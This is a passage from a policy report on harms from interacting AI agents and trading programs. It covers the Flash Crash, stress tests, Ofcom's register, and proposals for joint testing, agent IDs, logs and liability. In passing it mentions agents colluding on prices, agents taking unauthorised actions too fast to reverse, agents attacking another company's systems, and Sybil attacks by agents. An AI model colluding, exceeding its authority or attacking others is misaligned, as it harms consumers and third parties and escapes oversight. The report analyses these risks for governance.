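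Their evidence is much stronger for improvements to single systems than for diffusion effects, which they illustrate with possible dangers but don't measure. Still, the pricing and team experiments support their point that tests of one model can miss how several will behave. The defence of model assessments is also convincing, because better safeguards against cyberattacks protect people even if no one studies the pharmacy agents.

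For interactions, Goemans and colleagues recommend better tests with several agents, identifiers that show whose agent did what, and rules for how agents communicate. They also consider oversight of whole companies, which is roughly what Anthropic's Risk Reports and the accord's safety teams provide, but warn that such oversight struggles "where responsibility is fragmented". They suggest that developers work with economists, social scientists and platform companies to understand diffusion effects. They add that forecasting these effects will be difficult because their current size is already hard to measure.

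## Regulators that already assess risk across firms

Financial regulators have dealt with programs that react to each other for much longer than AI regulators have. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell suddenly, and the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points lower. The crash led to new powers to stop trading and new records of who had traded. Some financial authorities also have a duty to look for risks that arise between firms, and Ofcom has a similar duty for online services in Britain.

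### Twenty-eight minutes in May 2010

Two American regulators investigated the flash crash together because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt on the day of the crash, and offers to buy were becoming scarce. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

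| Time (afternoon) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the price falls by 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders pass contracts back and forth among themselves, and the price falls by another 1.7 per cent |
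| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically stops E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadies and begins to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers disappear from the market for many individual shares, and some shares trade for a penny or for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The fund company's program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of all E-Mini trading in the previous minute, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using a mixture of staff and programs that also took account of price and time.

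A rule based on trading volume works only if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, their trades alone would have justified selling another 2,430 contracts, about 12 times as many as they had kept.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. The fund company's program followed its rule, and the high-frequency traders kept their holdings within their usual limit of three to four thousand contracts. Other firms' programs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. There, many firms' systems automatically paused trading so that staff could check whether the prices were real. This is a sensible precaution for one firm, but so many firms paused at once that too few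 buyers remained. The trades at a penny and at $100,000 were made at "stub quotes", prices that dealers post only to meet a formal duty to keep quoting.

The selling program might have done little damage on a calm day with plenty of real buyers, although it looks badly designed in hindsight because it ignored the price.

### The search for a culprit

MarketWatch blamed an algorithm in its headline, and the regulators' figures partly support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors selling for longer-term reasons, including the fund company, sold more than 80,000 in total, while similar buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program, sales would have been roughly 45,000, less than those buyers bought. But some buyers may have bought only because the price had fallen, so this calculation can't show that the market would have stayed calm.

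NBC5 reported that the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, told Congress that one seller had accounted for about 9 per cent of E-Mini trading as prices fell, and that nothing suggested it had done anything wrong by placing the order. Another CFTC commissioner, Chilton, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

High-frequency traders were the other main suspects. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of individual E-Mini trades to compare the day of the crash with the three days before it. They found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, but normal trading can still make a fall worse. Themis Trading, a brokerage that criticises high-frequency trading, quotes a later study by the economist Albert Menkveld, which used data from the fund company. On one reading of its results, the crash was "the product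 of agent interaction".

In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which in his case meant placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. His orders may have added to the pressure on prices on the day of the 2010 flash crash, but the regulators' explanation of the crash doesn't depend on them. Regulators who focused on catching spoofers could leave the market just as fragile.

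### Trading halts and a record of every order

The five-second pause in the E-Mini worked although nobody yet knew what was wrong. The exchange stopped trading for everyone, so sellers had to wait too. In the stock market, individual firms paused on their own, which made matters worse because each pause removed a possible buyer while others went on selling.

After the crash, regulators and exchanges extended this idea to individual shares. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* describes several of the first reforms, including an end to stub quotes. The table shows which of the three questions each of the main measures addresses.

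| Measure | What it does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Halts for single shares, from June 2010 | Stop trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes | Who can act |
| Rules for cancelling trades, from September 2010 | Let firms know in advance which extreme trades the exchanges will undo | Who can act, once the harm has happened |
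| Price bands, from 2013 | Block trades too far from a share's recent price | Who can act |
| Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered in 2012 | Collects orders for shares and options from exchanges and brokers in one database | Who can see |

Halts have side effects. On 24 August 2015, the new rules caused almost 1,300 halts, mainly in funds that trade like shares, and those funds became harder to value. Prices can also swing more as they approach the limit, because traders rush to finish before the market stops.

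The audit trail addresses a delay that regulators faced in 2010. They published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash but needed until 30 September to explain it fully, according to the list of reports in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The audit trail lets them follow an order from broker to exchange in one database, without first combining dozens of sets of records. But brokers began reporting to it only in 2020, and it doesn't cover futures, so it still wouldn't include the E-Mini trades that started the crash.

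None of these measures requires anyone to look for dangerous combinations of trading programs before a crash. The SEC and the CFTC had set up a joint advisory committee before 6 May because their markets were becoming more closely connected, but the committee did not prevent the crash that day. In July 2010, as part of its response to the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which is made up mostly of financial regulators and must identify risks to the financial system.

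### Supervising the financial system as a whole

This kind of oversight is called macroprudential supervision. Ordinary bank supervisors check whether each bank could survive a crisis, while macroprudential supervisors examine what would happen if every bank and fund tried to protect itself at the same time. Selling bonds to raise cash is prudent for one fund, but if every fund does it, bond prices fall and they all need more cash.

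In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a legal duty to identify, monitor and act on risks to the whole financial system. It can direct regulators to take certain measures and recommend that they take others. This answers the first and third questions, but the Bank still has to find out how firms would react to each other.

For years the Bank has run stress tests, in which banks calculate what they would lose in an imaginary crisis. These tests involve real firms but usually cover only one kind of firm. Computer models of the whole system cover every kind, but they are poor at reproducing how people behave under pressure. In June 2023, after market crises in 2020 and 2022, the Bank began an exercise that combined the two approaches.

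### Fifty firms in one imaginary crisis

The Bank of England (2024) calls this exercise the system-wide exploratory scenario and says it was the first of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect security deposits from both. Together they accounted for more than 60 per cent of trading in gilts, the British government's bonds. The Bank also interviewed about 20 other firms.

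In the scenario, political tensions cause a shock lasting ten working days. Interest rates on gilts rise by 1.15 percentage points, company bonds lose value, and a medium-sized hedge fund collapses. In the first round, each firm worked out how the shock would affect it day by day and explained what it would do. The Bank then added up the answers and compared what firms expected of each other.

In the second round, the Bank told the firms what it had found. It made the scenario harsher because the first answers implied that the firms' own reactions would push company bond prices down further. The firms then reconsidered their plans. If the scenario had stayed fixed, the test would have left out the firms' effects on each other, just as the separate tests of the pharmacy agents did.

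One mismatch concerned "repo", a short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent cash needs. The banks' answers suggested that over a third of these managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have refused. Most banks had enough money to lend but didn't want to take more risk on their clients after a hedge fund failed.

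A fund manager that tested its plan alone, assuming the loan would arrive, could have passed. A bank that tested its plan to refuse new loans could also have passed. Only someone with both sets of answers could see that the plans were incompatible.

The firms also poorly estimated the extra deposits that clearing houses would require. A typical bank's estimate was nine times as large as the clearing houses' own. The banks were too cautious in this case, but the Bank warned that the same methods could produce estimates that were too low in a different crisis.

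Sellers of sterling company bonds each planned modest sales, but their combined sales were too large for the banks that normally buy bonds and hold them until other buyers arrive. This was the clearest result that no single firm could have found.

| Sellers of high-quality sterling company bonds | Planned sales |
|---|---|
| Pension schemes and the funds that manage their interest-rate risk | £4 billion |
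| Insurers | £1.5 billion |
| Investment funds open to withdrawals | £1 billion |
| Banks | £1 billion |
| **Total** | **£7.5 billion** |

Banks were willing to hold about £4 billion of these bonds, and five banks accounted for 85 per cent of that. Investors looking for bargains would have bought too slowly to take the rest at once. The Bank concluded that the market could "jump to illiquidity", so that sellers would find buyers only at much lower prices.

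The gilt market only just absorbed the sales, which used up 70 per cent of what banks were willing to hold before demanding better terms. Sales of another £0.5 billion of long-term gilts, a small amount for such a large market, could have used up the rest.

These figures are based on what firms said they would do, which may differ from what they would do in a panic. The sample favoured large firms, and the results depended on their holdings on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were, on balance, lending money in the gilt repo market at that time, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if the same shock came then and banks cut this lending by 10 per cent, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion more in gilts, which would more than double the total sales in the exercise. The exercise took 17 months, and its results were partly out of date by the time they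 were published.

The Bank used the findings to support a new facility that lets it lend directly to pension funds and insurers in a severe gilt crisis. According to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, a second exercise using the same method began in December 2025 and covers private markets, where companies raise money away from public exchanges. The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out the hypothetical downturn the exercise will use.

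### Trading agents and shared models

Financial authorities have started to apply this way of thinking to AI. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system, examined how features of AI could worsen familiar financial risks. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) explain that if many institutions rely on the same model, one flaw or corrupt update could make them all fail together. They note that traditional stress tests don't capture this risk well, because the tests trace what banks owe each other, and banks can share a model without owing each other anything.

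Flash crashes have so far done limited damage to the financial system, partly because prices recovered quickly and few institutions were involved. Cecchetti and colleagues fear that AI could spread such a crash beyond high-frequency traders by making the rest of the system react faster.

The committee thinks existing tools are probably sufficient if authorities adjust them. Banks may need to hold more capital or cash, and trading halts may have to cover more markets and happen more often. The committee also suggests that AI providers should bear some of the losses their products cause. It warns that supervisors who use only conventional tools will be "blind to emerging risks". The committee bases this advice on reasoning about known financial crises and has no measurements of how much AI has increased these risks.

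The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published proposals on 10 June 2026. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports that the Board warned of agents that take unauthorised actions too quickly for people to reverse them. It proposed "sound practices" for financial companies, such as monitoring where they use AI and applying staff controls to agents as if they were "synthetic employees". The practices are not binding, and comments on the proposals closed on 22 July.

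Staff controls would help a bank stop an agent that exceeds its authority. They would do less about failures like the one in 2010, when the programs stayed within their limits. Even a body created to protect the whole system can end up recommending controls for individual firms, because each firm can adopt them without the others.

Supervisors have also begun to question banks about AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese models, whether they use agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from serious disruption. Each bank answers only for itself, but a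 supervisor that asks all of them the same question can find out how many depend on the same model.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has asked whether trading agents need limits that apply across the whole market. The Flash Crash is one argument for such limits, because the exchange's pause helped, while the pauses that individual firms had set took buyers out of the market. If every bank told its agent to stop trading after a 5 per cent fall, each rule would look cautious, but the agents might all stop trading at once. A common limit would let an authority decide when trading stops, though it could also make agents rush to sell beforehand.

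A system-wide scenario would be harder to run with trading agents. In 2023, the Bank could ask managers what they would do and why. A manager may not know what an agent would do, so the firm would have to run the agent through the scenario. The Bank would also have to feed the results back to all the agents repeatedly, or connect them to one simulated market, to include reactions between firms.

### Ofcom's register of risks

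Ofcom has a comparable task outside finance. The UK's Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services, mainly search engines and services where users can share content. The Act starts with an assessment by Ofcom, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act.

Ofcom must first study how illegal content and content harmful to children cause harm across all these services. It looks at features such as private messaging and anonymous accounts, who uses a service, and how it makes money. It publishes the evidence in a Register of Risks. The first register on illegal content appeared in December 2024, and one on harm to children followed in April 2025.

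Ofcom then turns the evidence into risk profiles. A provider answers questions about its service, for example whether children use it and whether users can send encrypted messages. The profile then lists the kinds of harm that Ofcom has linked to each of the service's features. The provider must take account of this list when it assesses its service, and then reduce the risks it finds. Ofcom can demand information from providers and fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

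This system can make a small provider consider a danger it has never seen on its own service. Providers under the Digital Services Act may learn about such dangers from the yearly report of the European Board for Digital Services, but they don't have to take the report into account in the same way.

The register also describes some harms that move between services. In a common grooming pattern, an adult meets a child on a game or social network and then persuades the child to continue on a private messaging app. Suppose one man contacts 200 children in a game and five of them follow him to an encrypted app. The game's provider can see the 200 friend requests but not what happens later, and the app's provider can see five new contacts but can't read the messages.

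The register describes this pattern, so both providers have a warning. The Act also requires the game's provider to consider whether its service could help someone commit a serious offence, so the provider can't ignore the first contact just because the abuse happens elsewhere. This is better than assessing only the content on the provider's own service.

But the risk profiles split the pattern up by service again. The game's provider learns that direct messages increase the risk of grooming, and the app's provider learns the same about encryption. Neither has to find out which services its users came from or moved to, or test its safeguards together with the other's. Ofcom relies largely on research and evidence from groups such as police forces and charities, so it can describe a common route between services but may not notice a new one until it has harmed people. Ofcom would have no reason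 to study the pharmacy agents, because they don't run on the kinds of service the Act covers.

### A duty, data and powers

The AI Office in Brussels has some of the information and powers that these regulators have. Signatories of the Code of Practice send it safety reports if their models pose systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, and it can demand documents and test models. But no law requires it to examine how models from different companies behave together. The Financial Policy Committee can't ignore such a question as easily, because its job is to find risks to the whole financial system.

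The Bank of England also had a kind of data that no AI regulator routinely collects. It asked both borrowers and lenders about the same loan and could see that their answers didn't match. The German fuel study likewise depended on a rule requiring every station to report its prices to one authority.

Regulators' power over all firms matters when no firm wants to act first. If only one bank promised more repo lending in a crisis, it would take on risk that its rivals avoided. A regulator can change the terms for every bank, and a central bank can lend the money itself.

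None of this guarantees that a regulator will act in time. In 2018, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined the risk that borrowing could force pension schemes to find large sums quickly. In September 2022, gilt prices fell sharply, and funds that managed pension schemes' interest-rate risk had to sell gilts to raise cash. Their sales pushed prices down further and forced them to sell more. Over three weeks, these funds and the pension schemes sold about £38 billion of gilts, and the Bank had to buy £19.3 billion to stop the spiral. Regulators called for much larger safety buffers only afterwards. The Committee had a duty and powers and knew about the risk, but it had underestimated how fast the funds would have to sell and how few buyers there would be.

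Financial regulators' authority is also limited when the risk comes from AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that most companies that develop AI models are not financial institutions, so the EU's macroprudential authorities can't regulate them. If such an authority found that most European banks' trading agents used the same flawed American model, it could press the banks to make changes, but it could not order the developer to fix the model.

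## Proposals to widen companies' duties

Unlike banks, few of the companies that build or use AI agents have a supervisor that monitors the whole market. Several proposals would instead require the companies to look beyond their own products. They might have to test their agents with other companies' agents, record messages between agents, or pay for harm that nobody looked for in time.

### Where one company's control ends

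The Australian government study by Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, is the most detailed guide to what companies can do. It sorts agent systems into three tiers by the rules that interacting agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept shared rules, which they may negotiate or take from a marketplace's terms. In "open environments", no central authority exists, and agents may meet unfamiliar agents with whom they share no rules.

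A company can change tiers without noticing, for example when a customer's AI agent starts using a service agent that the company built for people.

In the study's example of a failure inside one organisation, a contractor asks the staff assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes the request to the booking agent in ordinary prose and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The company can fix this alone by making its agents use a form with required fields, so the booking agent has to ask when a field is empty.

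A form may not be enough when two organisations are involved. In another example, a buyer's agent orders coffee, giving the quantity as 18 and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Each company can improve its own agent, but they need a shared agreement to define the terms, require joint tests and settle who pays for the wrong delivery. The operator of the platform between them can also enforce a message format and provide a place to test.

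In an open environment, one agent can carry out a Sybil attack by registering many identities that vouch for each other until a stranger's agent trusts it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A company can limit what its agent may do with unfamiliar agents and test it against hostile ones. But preventing the attack requires a public identity system that links each agent to an accountable person, and no widely trusted system exists.

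The pharmacy agents fit the middle tier, because the wholesaler's terms of sale bind its customers. The wholesaler could add a rule that no order may exceed last year's sales by more than a tenth. This would protect the small pharmacy even if the chain never examined its own agent.

Shared rules work less well when the members profit from the harm. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents collude, so the rules would have to make monitoring compulsory. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may have little reason to require that monitoring.

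Some risks are no existing actor's responsibility. Nobody has the standing to issue and revoke identities for all agents on the open internet. No single operator can stop a failure spreading through several platforms, and operators have neither a forum for acting together nor clear legal protection if they do. Companies discover many failures internally and do not disclose them. Some harms come from many reasonable actions, so a victim has no decisive contributor to pursue. The study describes these gaps for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations.

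### Testing with likely partners

Nugteren's policy brief for Mila recommends that EU guidance and standards include interaction testing by companies. A provider that can foresee its system meeting other agents would test how the system behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems that pursue different goals. It wouldn't have to test the system with every possible partner.

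The pharmacy example suggests how much a provider could learn by testing its agent with a few well-chosen partners. In a test where every delivery was 80 per cent of the order, the chain's agent would settle on ordering 125 boxes and look harmless. Suppose its provider instead connected it to three simulated wholesalers. As before, each has 120 boxes a week, the chain needs 100 and the small pharmacy orders 50.

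| How the simulated wholesaler divides its stock | Chain's order in week 5 | Small pharmacy's delivery in week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same percentage of every order | 178 | 26 |
| The same percentage, but ignoring anything above last year's sales of 100 and 50 | 244 | 40 |
| Small customers first | 416 | 50 |

The chain's order keeps climbing in all three tests, so the provider could find the problem even if it never thought of the first wholesaler. This weakens the objection that there are too many combinations to test. But the provider would have to look at the orders, because two of the three tests would look fine if it checked only whether the small pharmacy received a fair share. Some behaviour also depends on a particular partner, as Lee found when a single model determined the price level in a simulated market.

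Nugteren also wants providers to document how their systems behave in competition and cooperation, which protocols the systems use and what they can do, and to state where they have not tested the systems with other agents. The pharmacy chain would then know what it still has to check. But providers could end up putting the same statement in every manual, because admitting that no test took place is much easier than running one. The statement would help more if large customers refused to buy untested agents, or if authorities asked why a foreseeable test was missing.

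Each company's responsibility would then depend on what it can see. Model providers would document the tendencies they know about, while the providers and deployers of systems, who see how people use them, would bear the main responsibility for testing in their own settings. This makes sense because a model developer doesn't know that one customer's agent must keep shelves full. But it leaves at least two companies with the main responsibility. The software firm could expect the pharmacy chain to run the test, and the chain could assume that the firm had already run it. When Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of agents, making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program helped more than having the agents review each other's work. A rule for companies could similarly name one of them as the lead.

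A duty based on what companies can see also gives them a reason to record less. If the chain stopped recording how much of each order arrived, it would have less to analyse. The duty would therefore have to cover what a company could reasonably find out, as well as what it already knows.

Nugteren's last testing proposal is a sandbox, a closed test environment where several providers can connect their systems before using them with real customers. She wants the method piloted before it becomes a binding standard. Reid and colleagues suggest similar joint tests for organisations that share rules, with simulated partners as a less realistic substitute when the real partners are unknown.

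Trade secrets are a manageable obstacle, because agents can exchange messages in a sandbox without their owners revealing any code or instructions. Companies could still learn a lot about each other from the replies, which is a minor problem for a buyer and a supplier, who exchange such messages anyway, but a serious one for competitors. If two petrol stations tested their pricing programs together, each would learn how the other responded to a price cut, which could help them keep prices high. Competition law restricts such exchanges. To limit what competitors learn, a neutral operator could run the test and tell each company only whether its own program had passed. Nugteren would leave some cartel-like cases to competition authorities.

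Joint tests would also burden small firms more. If a year of tests costs €50,000, a software firm with 2,000 pharmacy customers would pay €25 per customer, while a competitor with 50 would pay €1,000. The wholesaler could reduce this difference by offering one test environment to every supplier of ordering agents, since it has to deal with all of them.

Test results soon go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of rivals but competes with dozens six months later. Agents may also change by learning from their interactions. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and Nugteren asks for guidance on when gradual learning counts as one.

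### Classing agents as high-risk by their autonomy

Better guidance on high-risk systems would not affect the pharmacy agents, which aren't on the AI Act's list of such systems. Nugteren therefore suggests that the European Commission consider adding agents above certain levels of autonomy or capability to the list. She draws on the "Risk Jump" that Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo proposed in 2025, under which a system would automatically count as high-risk once it reached a high degree of autonomy, whatever its field.

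Nugteren would refine this by considering two properties together. The first is whether an agent acts only when prompted or can start actions on its own, long after the original instruction. The second is how many tools it can use and how sensitive they are. Access to bank accounts, for example, is much more sensitive than access to a search engine.

The pharmacy chain's agent might well qualify, because it places orders every week without a prompt and spends the chain's money. Its provider would then have to manage foreseeable risks and, after the sale, analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The agent that rewrites CVs would probably remain exempt, because it waits for the applicant and only suggests text. Yet its advice helped keep returning applicants off the shortlist, and the two programs that raised the textbook's price to $24 million were also very simple. Autonomy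 is only a rough guide to how much harm a system can do in combination with others.

A threshold would also be easy to avoid. A provider could add a button for an employee to approve each order, then describe the agent as a tool under human control. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who get a steady flow of such requests start to approve them by reflex. A threshold might also make a small firm meet all the duties for high-risk systems because its harmless scheduling agent acts independently. Nugteren's two-part test would spare some of these firms, but it would be harder to apply than a single threshold.

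### Identifying the agents and recording what they did

Tests can't include agents that don't exist yet, so somebody also has to be able to work out after an incident which agents interacted and what happened. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the evidence is usually split between the victim, who can see what an agent did but not whose it is, and the company hosting the agent's model, which has records for every account but can't easily tell which session caused the damage. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, each company investigated separately, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

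*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems that would make this easier. "Identity binding" links an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a number plate and a vehicle register link a car to its driver. Certification confirms facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID holds this information for one "instance", a running copy with its own user, tools and memory. Identifying the instance matters because two pharmacies may run the same software with different instructions.

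If agents carry IDs, a trusted intermediary could keep each owner's name and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a legal case. Getting IDs adopted is harder, since an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues suggest that certified agents could avoid uncertified ones, much as browsers warn people about insecure websites. That would encourage companies to join, but it could also shut out people who run their own agents and have no commercial platform to issue them an ID.

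Anita Srinivasan argues that lawmakers should make identification and record-keeping compulsory. Technical standards for tracing agents' actions are already in development, but no law requires companies to use them. She wants a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording which agent acted, which instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it.

Suppose a pharmacy's agent asks a delivery firm's agent to send insulin at 2 to 8 degrees. The delivery firm's agent enters this as "temperature class 2", which means refrigerated in its own system, and passes the job to a courier's agent. In the courier's system, class 2 means room temperature. The insulin arrives warm and a patient becomes ill. Each company supplied its own agent, and its records show that the agent followed its rules.

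*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists several possible causes of an incident after a handover between agents: the agent that started the process, the data the second agent received, a malicious agent or tool, faulty communication, and the way someone deployed the agent. An investigator would need records to tell these apart.

| What the logs must contain | What it would show in the insulin case |
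|---|---|
| One job number that all three companies use, with times | That the three sets of records concern the same parcel |
| Each agent's ID, version, developer and operator | Whom to ask, and whether an update had changed the agent |
| Every message exactly as one agent sent it and the next received it | That "2 to 8 degrees" became "class 2" at the second step |
| How each agent interpreted the message | That the courier's agent took class 2 to mean room temperature |
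| The standing instructions and code lists in force that day | That both firms used their own codes correctly |
| Calls to tools and their results | That the courier's agent booked an ordinary van |
| A signature that exposes later changes | That no company had edited its records after the patient fell ill |

Srinivasan's proposal covers parts of the second and third rows. Reid and colleagues recommend recording agents' interpretations and having each company sign its own part of the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need, among other things, documents about the system and sometimes access to it. The instructions and tool records come closer to meeting those needs.

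This log would contain a patient's prescription, an address and three companies' private instructions, so collecting all of it in one database would create a new risk. Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep and give investigators on request. Each company could therefore store its own records, delete them after a fixed period and open them only for an authorised investigation. Small firms would still have to pay for secure storage, though the amount of detail in the logs could depend on how much harm an agent can do.

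Logs of handovers also miss agents that never contact each other. The German pricing programs exchanged no messages, and the CV-writing agent had no connection to the employer's screening system. In the pharmacy case, the logs would record the chain's orders, but the small pharmacy took no part in them, so someone would first have to suspect that they were connected to its empty shelf. Where a harm has no decisive step, as Reid and colleagues point out, even a complete log can only show that all the agents contributed.

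### Making companies pay

Lawmakers could rely on liability instead of any of these duties. Companies would choose their own tests and logs, and pay if their agents caused harm. Officials would not have to predict which combinations are dangerous. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses the economic principle that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a defective agent this is often the provider, because users may be unable to recognise the defect or change the agent. In the pharmacy case it might be the wholesaler, which only has to cap orders.

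The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

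The directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage. If the insulin patient's loss is €90,000 and all three companies are liable, the patient could collect everything from the courier's software supplier, which would then have to recover what it could from the other two. This protects the patient if one company is bankrupt, but it could ruin a small supplier if the other two can't pay.

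The directive covers injury and certain damage to property and data, but financial loss or discrimination alone is not enough for a claim. Drivers who paid too much for petrol and applicants who were left off a shortlist would need another law. The insulin patient would still have to prove that at least one product was defective, even though each followed its own code list correctly.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan supports this principle but points out that the law doesn't settle who is responsible when three companies' agents interact. Legislators could make each company liable for the full damages or divide the damages by fault. They could also presume that the developer of the agent that directed the others is mainly responsible, unless that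 developer proves otherwise.

That presumption would give one company a clear reason to investigate its partners. It fits the insulin delivery better than the medicine shortage, because in the shortage neither the chain's agent nor the wholesaler's agent directed the other.

*Blaming the Machine* favours joint liability for negligent companies and users of generative AI. It finds a precedent in Nevada, which generally makes each negligent party pay only its own share but keeps joint liability for spills of toxic substances. The paper also notes that joint liability among the other parties would not restore the compensation a victim loses when blame moves from the AI system to the victim alone, as happened in 24 per cent of the records in its study of mock jurors.

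Contracts can divide these costs in advance. Gabison and Xian note that AI providers fear open-ended risks because they can't anticipate how customers will use their systems, so clear legal rules followed by contracts may suit both providers and customers. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that collective behaviour can harm people whom no contract covers. The small pharmacy's patients, for example, have no contract with the chain or its software supplier.

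### Whether the prospect of paying makes anyone look

The prospect of paying damages will lead a company to test for a harm only if it expects victims to win. Suppose three companies' agents together cause €10 million of harm a year, and a €200,000 test would reveal the problem early enough to fix it cheaply. The table is based on the assumption that the companies would share any damages equally.

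| Chance that the victims prove their case | Expected damages in total | Each company's share | Is the test worth it for one company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €100,000 | €33,000 | No |
| 4% | €400,000 | €133,000 | No, although the three companies together would save money |
| 10% | €1 million | €333,000 | Yes, unless it expects another company to pay for the test |

The test is worth far more than it costs in every row, but the prospect of damages leads a single company to run it only in the last row. Even then, each company may wait for the others to run it. The figures also assume that the companies already suspect the harm and can estimate its size, which is unlikely when nobody has looked for it.

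Liability may well be hard to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether existing liability rules can deal with harm from AI, partly because such harm is hard to trace and responsibility is spread over many parties. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent learns a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents on a shared platform. There may then be no single person whose choices explain what the agent did.

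Good logs would make liability more effective by making claims easier to prove. But a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep as few records as it can. It may also avoid testing, because where liability depends on carelessness, a company that discovers a dangerous combination can no longer argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Under the EU directive's stricter rule, ignorance is a weaker defence, but the victim still has to connect the harm to a defective product. For interaction harms, liability works best alongside a duty to test and keep records, because that duty applies before anyone knows whom to sue.

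*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) draws on company law to address harm that no single agent fully caused. A court can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee made the decisive mistake, and similar legal structures might cover a group of agents. The insulin patient would then not have to identify the faulty step. But a firm's directors can order an investigation and change how its employees work, whereas the pharmacy, the delivery firm and the courier have no common management. A law that treated their agents as one group would still have to specify who acts for that group.

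## Proposals to give the task to a public body

A public body could act for everyone affected, including the small pharmacy's patients. In the pharmacy case, it would collect figures from the companies on both sides and notice that the small pharmacy's deliveries fell as the chain's orders rose. It could then test the two agents together, investigate what went wrong, and tell other makers of ordering agents what to look for. Most proposals cover only part of this job, and several would give it to an existing authority.

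### New tasks for the AI Office

Nugteren would start with official guidance from the AI Office in Brussels on joint investigations, because no provider can find the cause alone when interacting systems cause harm. The guidance would cover when providers should investigate together, what they should share at a minimum, and what the AI Office does if an incident affects several countries. Volunteers would first try out ways of publishing the results.

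She would also let researchers, campaign groups and users send the AI Office evidence of suspected incidents. The patients' organisation in the hiring example could then report its members' rejections.

Nugteren designed these measures to work through existing channels, which makes them quick to adopt but limits what they can achieve. For example, guidance alone can't force the maker of the CV-writing agent to open its records. Gardhouse and colleagues add that providers of AI systems must investigate serious incidents, but no specific rule requires them to report their findings. An authority that wanted to compare two companies' findings would have to request them from each company.

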